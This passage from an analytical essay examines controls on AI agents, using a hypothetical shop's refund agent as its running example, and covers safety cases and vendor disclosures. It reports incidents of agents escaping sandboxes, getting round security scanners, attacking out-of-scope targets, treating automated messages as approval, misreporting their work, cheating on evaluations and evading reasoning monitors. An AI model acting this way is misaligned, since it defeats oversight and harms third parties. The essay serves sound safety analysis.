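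A company therefore can't take either 17 or 81 percent as its own miss rate. If nine in ten of the dangerous actions its agents attempted were like Anthropic's cases and the rest were like the ambiguous ones, the rate would be about 23 percent. With an even split, it would be about 49 percent. Clearer instructions could then do more for safety than a slightly better classifier.

Ji and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, so their results also don't show that people should take over the ambiguous cases. The share of tasks completed safely rose only from 29.7 percent with no permission checks to 32.8 percent with auto mode. A user who knows which jobs are hers has information that the classifier lacks, but it helps only if she reads the permission prompt.

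Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The models themselves evidently provided most of the protection, so the test is weak evidence about the classifier.

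### Fewer, larger decisions

Defenders of human approval can reply that these studies tested people on the wrong task. Someone who skims the two-hundredth prompt of the day might still judge a few important decisions well. Anthropic's data offer some support for this. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests.

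This suggests that people do read plans, or at least have opinions about them. A plan describes what the agent will do in terms the user understands, whereas a single command may make sense only to someone who has followed the previous fifty. A plan can also reveal, before the agent acts, that it has misunderstood an ambiguous instruction.

The 39 percent rejection rate doesn't show how often users catch dangerous plans. They may reject a plan because they prefer another design or have changed their minds, and few or none of the rejected plans may have been dangerous. Testing whether people judge plans better than commands would require inserting dangerous plans and counting how many of them users refuse, as Anthropic did with commands. Mistakenly approving a plan could also do more harm, because one plan may authorise a hundred actions.

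There are strong reasons to refer fewer decisions even without the 39 percent figure. The shop's agent makes about 180 tool calls a day, so an employee with half an hour to review them would have about ten seconds for each. If fixed limits and a classifier handled the routine calls and referred only six a day, she would have five minutes for each, which is long enough to read the complaint and look at the photograph.

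Adding a second approver helps less than it seems if both are tired. If each independently catches 13.6 percent of dangerous requests, together they would catch only about 25 percent. They might catch fewer, because each may assume the other has read the request. Two-person approval is more useful for rare, large decisions, especially if the second person has to form a view before learning the first person's decision.

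The shop could also measure its own reviewers' detection rate by occasionally inserting a fake request that they should refuse, such as a 4,000-dollar refund for a kettle. The control plane would block any payment. Fake requests might also keep reviewers more alert, because bad requests would be less rare. Too many would waste the reviewers' time and bring the fatigue back.

Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, and its earlier post said that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful review of such changes. This advice is consistent with the 13.6 percent figure if engineers who are responsible for a live system and have only a few decisions to make are much more careful than paid testers. That seems likely, but Anthropic's study doesn't test it.

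Some of its customers already divide the work this way. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who uses auto mode for all his coding but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both kept human approval for communication, which is much of what the shop's agent does.

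The Nuro engineer also let an agent run from ten one evening until five, which left him three proposed code changes to review in the morning. The delay in review did no harm because the changes were only proposals. The shop could likewise hold unusual refunds overnight for an employee to review, and she would need to see the customer's message and the photograph.

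## Harm that comes from the agent's own choices

Suppose the shop corrects every kind of operator error. Its settings are right, its instructions are clear, and an alert employee reads each referral. The agent can still do harm, because it chooses its own actions. The disputes over Replit and Kiro showed how hard it is to separate these two causes afterwards. Two questions about an incident help:

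- **The operator question:** would a faultless operator with this agent have prevented the harm?
- **The agent question:** would a well-behaved agent under this operator have prevented it?

A faultless operator avoids every mistake that a competent person could have avoided with the information available at the time, but still uses the agent for the job. Without that last condition, the operator could prevent any harm from the agent by not using it. A well-behaved agent does only what its user has authorised, asks when it is unsure, and takes as much care as a competent employee.

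| Would a faultless operator have prevented it? | Would a well-behaved agent have prevented it? | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Somebody misplaces a decimal point in the price list and sets the refund limit too high, so the agent refunds 4,000 dollars |
| No | Yes | The agent tells a customer to keep using a cracked kettle |
| Yes | Yes | An employee writes "cancel the duplicate orders", and the agent cancels two orders that a family placed on purpose |
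| No | No | A customer sends a convincing photograph of somebody else's broken kettle |

The cracked kettle example belongs in its row only if the agent's job includes writing its own emails. If a competent shop would have restricted the agent to approved messages, the operator could also have prevented the harm. In the example of the family's orders, a clearer instruction or a question from the agent would have been enough to prevent the harm.

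Someone may be at fault even when correcting either the person's mistake or the agent's would not have prevented the harm. Suppose an employee sends a customer's record to the wrong courier in the morning, and the agent sends the same record to the same courier in the afternoon. Correcting only one mistake would still leave the courier with the record, so it is worth checking whether correcting both would have helped.

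A control plane that previews cancellations and rejects odd refund limits reduces the harm caused by operator errors. A vendor can show this by counting those errors before and after installing the control plane, but the count is not evidence about the agent's advice on the cracked kettle.

### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, often despite having little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

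The operator question could make this worse. In hindsight, some setting would have prevented almost every incident, and the employee who clicked "approve" is the easiest person to find. Anyone asking the question therefore has to treat the whole organisation as the operator and judge it on what it could have known. In Anthropic's study, 910 of 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command. If the shop's employee makes the same mistake, replacing her would probably not help, and changing the job is more useful.

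The opposite objection is that blaming the agent excuses poor engineering. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they then attacked real targets. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI explained that the agent had persistently pursued its assigned objective.

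Both accounts can be right. The agents needed the internet connection to reach anybody, and well-behaved agents would have left strangers alone even with one. Willison's point is a good reply to an operator who treats misbehaviour as bad luck, because an operator who can predict misbehaviour has more reason to guard against it. But another operator may need to give the same agent internet access for its work, and then the agent's behaviour matters more.

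### Overeager agents

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, trying to help but going beyond what the user would approve. It may make a mistake, such as mistaking a shared resource for its own. Somebody may have hijacked it through prompt injection. Or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it did not currently see this in practice. Overeager actions are hard to detect because they look like ordinary problem-solving.

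The two questions give the following answers for cases that Anthropic adapted from its incident log:

| What the agent tried to do | Faultless operator | Well-behaved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Delete shared branches after a vague request to tidy up | Yes, by naming the branches | Yes, by asking which ones |
| Search for other credentials after a login failed | Only if the job allowed the operator to keep them out of reach | Yes, by reporting the failure |
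| Post a script on an outside service while debugging | Only if the job allowed the operator to block the service | Yes, by asking first |
| Repeat a software release with a failed safety check turned off | Yes, by making it impossible to skip the check | Yes, by stopping |

A well-behaved agent would have prevented all four, but this doesn't show that agents cause most harm, because Anthropic keeps this log to record misbehaviour by agents. A log of wrong settings would have the opposite bias. The operator's answers are more informative. Two of them depend on whether the agent could have done its job without the access it misused, and a coding agent on a developer's machine can often access credentials.

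### An agent that kept trying

In July 2026, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model that OpenAI had trained to work alone for very long periods and that had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, then paused it because the model did things that existing tests had not revealed.

In one case, OpenAI told the agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent instead followed the instructions that came with the public benchmark it was working on, which were to post results to GitHub. A sandbox should have blocked the post, but after an hour the agent found a flaw in the sandbox and published the results. Earlier models had given up when blocked. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already used the method, and six later record entries cited it.

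The benchmark's instructions might explain why the agent tried to post publicly, but they didn't authorise it to break out of a sandbox. A well-behaved agent would have stayed inside. A faultless operator would have prevented the escape only if competent staff should have found the flaw before the agent did.

In another case, the agent tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. A security scanner blocked it, and the agent got around the scanner through steps that each looked acceptable. It stated this purpose openly, both to the user and in its reasoning. Anybody reading along could have stopped it, but few people will read along with an agent that works for days.

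OpenAI changed both the model and the controls. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to remember them. It also built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, can pause it, and alerts the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity.

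That judgement seems to rest partly on luck. In one of the misses, the agent issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The replay is also weaker evidence than a large set of new tests would be, because random variation means a replayed session might not repeat the original behaviour.

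### Harm outside the operator's own systems

An agent can also harm people who never chose to use it. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

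A well-behaved agent would have kept to the public files. How much the operator contributed to the harm depends on the agent's task. If the agent needed only published statistics, OpenAI could have given it a copy instead of a connection to the portal. If it had to search the web freely, a competent operator might have allowed the connection, in which case the harm came mainly from the agent's choice. Medicare's administrators could perhaps have protected the files better, but they could not set rules for OpenAI's agent or switch it off.

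### A test that changes one thing at a time

An incident involves one operator and one agent, so the answers to both questions are partly guesses. In a test, researchers can replace either the operator or the agent and keep the other. AISI did something close to this before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It placed OpenAI's models in a simulated cyber test and counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack against targets outside the test's scope. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

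GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. So the choice of agent made a large difference under the same operator. But GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it couldn't complete an attack, even if it was no more restrained than the others.

AISI also made the operator's instructions clearer, restricting the test to a list of local systems. Even then, GPT-6 Astra sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so ambiguous instructions can't fully explain these attacks.

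Before an attack, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission, and an automatic message left the decision to the agent. The model sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the message had probably not come from a person. Help Net Security reports that the two older models never asked. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, so the 29.2 percent partly measures what happens when nobody is there to answer, as is the case at the shop at night.

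AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, so the figure does not measure how often they would occur in ordinary use. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model proposed an attack after a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged unusual methods. AISI considers the main limitation to be that a model may behave differently when it detects a simulation. It concluded only that the model might attempt the same thing elsewhere.

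OpenAI's test ranked the models in the opposite order. OpenAI modelled the test on the Hugging Face incident and gave the models difficult or impossible tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised scope 48 percent of the time without additional safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

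The most likely explanation is that a model can improve at one kind of restraint and get worse at another. A company choosing an agent therefore shouldn't rely on a single scope test, especially one that the developer built around a failure it was trying to fix. The company can't rely on the agent's own account either, because AISI found that every model it tested for cheating on evaluations tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report this when asked.

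### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day AISI published its results, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

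The model also gave up less often on hard tasks than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. The long-horizon model illustrates this trade-off, because the persistence that helped it solve problems also kept it looking for a way out of the sandbox.

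OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra rather than release it behind stricter outer controls, such as a tighter sandbox and more requests for approval. This suggests that OpenAI doubted such controls could make up for the model's behaviour, at least without making the product much less useful. The decision is moderate evidence, because OpenAI also had reason to hold back a model that misreports its work simply because it is a poor product, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents.

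This failure is also hard for a control plane to prevent. A rule can block a forbidden tool, but the scope of a task often depends on what the user had in mind, which the check doesn't receive. Misreporting is easier to handle from outside, since the shop can compare the agent's report with the payment service's entries. Where there is no independent record, such as of whether the agent read the customer's complaint, the shop has little but the report to go on.

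OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it describes in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as a model for users' hardest projects. The published test results don't clearly show that it fixes GPT-6 Astra's problems. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes the similar scores harder to trust.

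### Whether a fixed control plane protects less over time

Suppose the shop installs a control plane and never changes it, but replaces the model behind its agent every few months. The chance that the agent gets around the controls during a task is:

P(bypass) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

The chance of success should rise as agents improve, because the flaws in the control plane stay the same while the agents get better at finding them. Persistence also raises the chance, even without more skill. If each try has an independent 1 percent chance of finding a flaw, an agent that gives up after ten tries succeeds about 10 percent of the time, and one that makes 300 tries succeeds about 95 percent.

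AISI has the clearest evidence. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and expected it to defeat every model released in 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports what happened when AISI instructed models to take control of the network's research section:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
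|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | 429 dollars |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every run | 15.4 hours | 168 dollars |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* lists 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. Success in all 12 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, which is still far from zero. The network stayed the same, so the change came from the models.

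These results overstate the danger to a well-run company in some respects. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' credential protections, and no security staff were responding to the attacks. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found no successful attacks by the model on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra was one of the models that later defeated Zero Energy, so the difference must come from the targets or the test conditions.

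The agents in Zero Energy were also following orders, so the test measured whether they could succeed, not whether they would try. Training can lower the chance of an attempt, but that chance has to keep falling as agents get better at succeeding. If an agent tries to get around its controls in one task in 1,000 and succeeds in 1 percent of those attempts, it gets through in one task in 100,000. If a later model succeeds in 50 percent of its attempts, it must try 50 times less often to keep the risk the same.

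Detection may weaken too. OpenAI found that, under adversarial conditions, Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, though mostly when researchers had told them to. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading them than GPT-6 Astra. AISI warns that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

More capable agents should also misread fewer order numbers and understand vague instructions better, and the shop can use them to search its own control plane for flaws. Wrong refunds might therefore become less common while the risk of a deliberate bypass grows, so total harm could rise or fall. Either way, the shop can't assume that last year's tests of the control plane still apply. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

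### Limits that hold whatever the agent intends

Defenders of control planes can reply that some limits don't depend on outwitting the agent. Oswal and Cadeddu want every agent's authority bounded, however good the model is. Suppose the shop pays refunds from a separate account that holds $5,000, and the bank allows no overdraft. An agent with access only to that account can't pay out more than $5,000, however capable it is.

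This is a strong reply, and it explains which controls should remain effective over time. Limits that work because the agent lacks something, such as a connection, a credential or money in an account, leave it little to overcome. If a limit instead depends on a task being difficult, such as finding a flaw in a sandbox or deceiving a reviewer, it weakens as that task gets easier. Most real limits combine the two. For example, the bank's software enforces the account balance, but the agent can interact with that software only through a narrow payment request.

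The reply no longer holds when the agent can obtain authority that nobody gave it, for example by persuading a person to act on its behalf. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and used them to deceive developers. The shop's agent could write a convincing message asking an employee to top up the refund account, and the 5,000-dollar limit would then depend on the employee's judgement. The OpenAI agent also had no authority over Medicare's non-public files, and even a perfect limit on what it could do inside OpenAI would have protected those files only if it also covered the connection to the outside.

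An agent can also do harm with the permissions its job requires. The shop can limit the number of emails the agent sends, but the effect of each email depends partly on how capable the agent is. With the same permission, a more capable agent could give a customer better advice about a kettle or deceive them more effectively.

### Harm that nobody can afford once

The shop made its refunds manageable by listing the possible losses, capping them, reversing some and learning from the rest. Rare, catastrophic harms are the hardest for a control plane to manage because all four methods fail against them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggests which harms belong in this group. OpenAI prioritises a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that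 improves itself.

A new risk has no history of losses on which to base rules. A control plane can cap only what it can count, such as dollars. If an agent plants malicious code in widely used software, the damage depends on how many people install it, which the operator can neither count nor limit. Some of that damage, such as a failure at a hospital, may be irreversible.

Stopping an agent helps only if someone can do it in time. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That was fast enough for a conversation with a chatbot, but it would be too slow to prevent harm that happens instantly.

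Learning by repetition is the most misleading of the four, because the record looks good until the catastrophe happens. Suppose one task in a million causes a loss of $1 billion and every other task is harmless. The average loss is $1,000 per task, yet an operator who runs 100,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of recording no loss (0.999999¹⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). After that many tasks without a loss, an operator who set the agent's permissions by its record would probably have given it more authority.

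Smaller failures can warn of larger ones. The unauthorised GitHub post did little harm, and OpenAI built tests from it. This approach works if a smaller failure resembling the catastrophe comes first and somebody acts on the warning. OpenAI's staff failed to act on a warning before the Hugging Face intrusion. AISI says that fully assessing a model also requires finding failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls this an urgent and open technical question.

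The remaining options are to keep the agent away from anything that could cause such a harm, or not to run it. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release for models that could create unprecedented ways to cause severe harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the company must be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling when it isn't confident enough in safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. A shop that buys the finished model has no say in that decision, but it can decide whether an agent that answers customer complaints needs command-line access.

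## How deployment documents state these limits

The shop needs to know what its controls cover to decide how much access its agent should have. It can test a refund limit, but it can't inspect the inside of a vendor's policy engine, so it will learn most of this from what the vendor publishes.

### Microsoft's list of limitations

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* for its Agent Governance Toolkit is unusually detailed, with twelve items as of May 2026. It states that the toolkit governs an agent's actions but not its reasoning, logs attempts rather than outcomes, and misses harm that comes from a combination of permitted actions.

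Microsoft also describes the toolkit as one of four layers. The other three are a filter on the model's text, isolation by containers and network rules, and the customer's own code, which has to catch errors specific to its business. The shop therefore has to write its own check for whether a buyer is owed a refund.

Seven of the items describe a gap, give an example, and list steps that customers can take now. In one example, an agent receives a token for sending email and still has it after moving on to a task that doesn't involve email. An attacker who takes over the agent during the second task can then send email. Microsoft suggests limiting the tools available for each task and using credentials that expire quickly. It was also working on revoking credentials automatically when the task changes. With this example, a shop owner who has never heard of "credential persistence" can still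 ask her developer whether her agent keeps its email token.

In another example, the toolkit can approve or deny an agent's request to subscribe to a feed of market prices, but it doesn't inspect the messages that follow. If the feed starts sending old prices, the log still shows an approved subscription. A misplaced decimal point in a supplier's price feed could lead to the shop's 4,000-dollar refund in the same way.

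The list has weaknesses as a guide for buyers. It doesn't rank the items, so the gap that can leave an agent with no rules comes ninth. The item before it covers how well the toolkit works without Microsoft's cloud, which is a selling point rather than a limitation. The list also doesn't estimate how often any of the gaps causes trouble.

Outside analysts identified three of the gaps: the missing rules, the leftover credentials, and the failure to track confidential documents. Microsoft credits the analysts by name and asks readers to report anything it has left out. That is good practice, but Microsoft's own developers had apparently not listed some of the most serious gaps, which suggests that the list is incomplete.

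It also goes out of date. In May, identifiers had one prefix for agents built with the toolkit's Python and .NET versions and another for those built with its TypeScript, Rust and Go versions. A rule that named only one prefix would therefore not apply to agents with the other. Microsoft planned to fix this in version 4.0. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an outside review, cites that version's release notes, so at least this item may no longer be accurate.

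### What the promotional claims add

Microsoft's promotional texts make more confident claims. At the launch in April, Microsoft (2026) told developers that governance was "a pip install and a few lines of configuration away" (pip is a standard program for installing Python software). According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), the toolkit was the first to address all ten of OWASP's listed risks to agents. OWASP is a non-profit group that works on software security. In May, Microsoft's *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (2026) claimed that the toolkit evaluates every tool call against policy before the call runs. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* reported that one of the toolkit's packages grades compliance with regulations.

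| Promotional claim | What the list of limitations adds |
|---|---|
| Governance takes one installation and a few lines of configuration | If those lines load no rules, the toolkit allows every action |
| The toolkit evaluates every tool call | It doesn't inspect what arrives through a feed after approving the subscription |
| It addresses all ten OWASP risks | It doesn't detect hidden instructions that corrupt an agent's reasoning |
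| It grades compliance with regulations such as the EU AI Act | It is not a "turnkey compliance solution" |

Both columns can be true, because a toolkit can address prompt injection by limiting what a misled agent may do, even if it never detects the injection. But a reader of the left-hand column alone would probably expect more than that. Help Net Security describes the toolkit as "mapping" its features to the ten risks, which means each risk has at least one feature aimed at it, but doesn't show how many attacks that feature stops.

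The toolkit also came with more than 9,500 automated tests, but it allows every action by default when no rules are loaded, and a test of that default would pass.

Cloud Wars, a trade publication, relayed a much stronger claim. It reported that an agent can't take an action the toolkit denies, and that Microsoft called this the difference between asking an agent to follow rules and making it "incapable of misbehaving". The claim about denied actions is reasonable if every action passes through the check, but misbehaviour also includes anything harmful that the rules permit. Cloud Wars then introduced the toolkit's features as ones that "make agents incapable of misbehaving", without any condition.

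Vendors can also overinterpret one another's results. PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts* says the 26.67 and 0 percent violation rates "should end the argument" over whether fixed rules are worth the engineering effort.

Products sometimes cover less than their names suggest. Microsoft introduced Agent 365 as "the control plane for AI agents". A week after its general release on 1 May 2026, Ragnar Heil, a blogger on a community site, listed its limitations, including that it covered only agents that act on behalf of a specific user. An agent that answers a shop's complaints overnight, without acting for any particular user, would apparently have been outside it.

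### Statements that say whom a product is for

Anthropic was more cautious about auto mode, Claude Code's substitute for human approval. In its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic says the setting reduces risk without eliminating it and recommends using it in isolated environments. It warns that the classifier may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous or if the classifier has too little information about the user's systems. Ji and colleagues later found a high miss rate when instructions were ambiguous.

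In its engineering post, Anthropic published the classifier's miss rate with the size of each sample, and compared auto mode with other ways users handle permissions. It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who read every request carefully. It therefore advises keeping careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

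This comparison, which Microsoft's list lacks, is useful because readers need to know the alternative to understand what "safer" means. But Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, so its users now include people who never chose it and may never have read the launch post.

The two architecture papers from 2026 also limit their claims. Oswal and Cadeddu say that their paper is not an evaluation, and their status table distinguishes components that exist from those the running system uses.

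Tallam excludes the accuracy of the model, the integrity of the hardware, attacks that extract information through timing, and attempts to overload the system. Tallam calls the architecture a necessary layer but not a sufficient one. In the same paper, Tallam claims to demonstrate the "foreclosure" of seven threats, which suggests they become impossible, but adds that the case studies behind this claim are not a proof of security.

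The architecture also needs the program that runs the agent to expose all seven checkpoints. A program that exposes only the point where the agent commits an action would score 1/7, or about 14 percent, on Tallam's measure of coverage. Tallam considers this the most consequential dependency outside the architecture's control, but mentions it only in the paper's discussion and conclusion, not in the abstract, which is all many readers will see.

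Even with these faults, such documents seem better than what most agent developers publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about external testing for 23. Some of these developers may have tested thoroughly and kept the results private, but buyers can't use results they can't see.

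### What a safety case adds

A list of limitations tells the shop what can go wrong, but it doesn't explain why anyone should think the rest is safe. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case for that. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A small one for the shop's refunds could look like this:

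| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can't pay out more than 5,000 dollars in a calendar day |
| Argument | Only the control plane can instruct the payment service, and it sets money aside for each refund before paying, so it can refuse any refund that would take the total past 5,000 dollars |
| Evidence | A list of the keys that the payment service accepts, and a test in which 30 simultaneous requests for 200 dollars produced exactly 25 payments |
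| Assumptions | Nobody issues another key, and store credit and replacement goods count towards the total |

Separating the parts lets a critic say exactly what is wrong. She might distrust the list of keys, or know that the shop doesn't count store credit. She might accept all the evidence but reject the argument, for example if the shop cited accurate tests of names and amounts to show that its agent gives safe advice.

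*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases for AI developers well before the incidents of 2026. Under this proposal, developers of the most advanced systems should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, meaning that they don't pose an unacceptable risk. The paper doesn't apply this to companies that build products on those systems, and a shop that buys such a product is even further removed.

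### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring new and complex behaviour.

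*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's requirements for documenting and reviewing training runs. The documentation has to cover the training, the sandboxes and the monitoring. Another staff member then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If a newly found problem, such as a security flaw, might undermine the argument, OpenAI must have a plan ready to pause every affected run.

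The written dissent is probably the most valuable part, because people who have spent months on a training run have a motive to believe their own argument. A veto protects less when everyone who holds one works for the company, although the proposal also gives auditors enough access to check the case.

Another rule pauses training automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. It would help if an alert went unanswered overnight, but not in a case like the June alert before the Hugging Face intrusion, which staff answered without stopping the test.

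In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It also trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. These attempts are useful evidence for a safety case because they test the sandbox against a model about as capable as the one it has to contain.

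Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards, work it described as complementing its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not elicit subversion.
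- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are much easier to investigate than "the model is safe". They also depend on one another. If monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, finding no attempts during internal use is much weaker evidence that there were none.

Apollo plans to publish the limitations of its assessment, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

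### A safety case the size of a shop

Apollo is committing six people for four months, and the shop can't hire that many for that long. But the shop's agent has three tools and a narrow job, so its safety case could fit on two pages, and an employee who didn't help set up the agent could write the dissent in an afternoon. She might ask whether store credit counts towards the daily cap.

The harder part may be deciding what the rules should be. Tallam observes that many companies' protections exist only as habits, and that companies underestimate the work of writing them down. An experienced employee may know not to let anyone keep a damaged electrical product, although the shop has no written rule about it. Rubinlake similarly advises companies to decide who owns the policy files, and expects this, rather than the software that enforces the rules, to be the main burden for most teams.

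The shop also needs to decide when the case expires, because a new model, a new tool or a higher refund limit could invalidate part of it. Under OpenAI's proposal, the shop would list these changes in advance and, when one occurred, pause the affected actions until someone had reviewed the evidence again.

### Rewriting the claim

Suppose the shop's owner has told her staff, "Our control plane makes the support agent safe." A more honest statement would have six parts. Both the shop and the details here are hypothetical.

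| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Actions covered | The control plane checks every refund, store credit and replacement. It refuses any worth more than 200 dollars, and any that would take the day's total above 5,000 dollars. The agent can open one customer's record per complaint, and at most 60 a day. |
| Actions not covered | Nothing checks whether a refund is deserved, whether an email reveals a customer's data, or whether its advice is safe. Agents that staff run under their own passwords are outside the control plane. |
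| Assumptions | The payment service accepts requests only from the control plane. The rules are loaded, which a test refund confirms every five minutes. Nobody has changed the limits. |
| Evidence | On 21 September 2026, version 2.3 paid exactly 25 of 30 simultaneous 200-dollar requests. With the same model and rules, 3,000 varied test complaints produced no refund to the wrong customer, so the rate for similar complaints is probably below 0.1 percent. We have not tested the agent's advice. |
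| Residual risk | The agent could pay out 5,000 dollars a day in undeserved refunds, or 10,000 dollars in a night that spans two days. It could leak 60 customers' records a day. It could also give advice that injures somebody, and we don't know how likely that is. |
| Who must act | The support manager answers refund alarms at any hour and can stop the agent. Our developer repeats the tests after any change to the model, tools or rules, and keeps the agent off until it passes. The vendor tells us within a day of learning that requests can skip the check. |

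Nobody could prove the owner's original sentence wrong, because she could always say she hadn't meant it to cover what happened. A single refund of 250 dollars would disprove the new statement. The new statement may also change what the shop does. A manager who reads that the agent's advice is untested and could injure somebody might restrict the agent to approved messages before a customer follows its advice and plugs in a cracked kettle.

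The shop might add a line about the data the control plane itself receives. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that refusing every unlisted action does not limit this data. Somebody can let the control plane read the full text of emails to apply a rule to them, and because the change blocks nothing, nobody may notice that the vendor's system now receives customers' complaints.

### Objections to disclaimers

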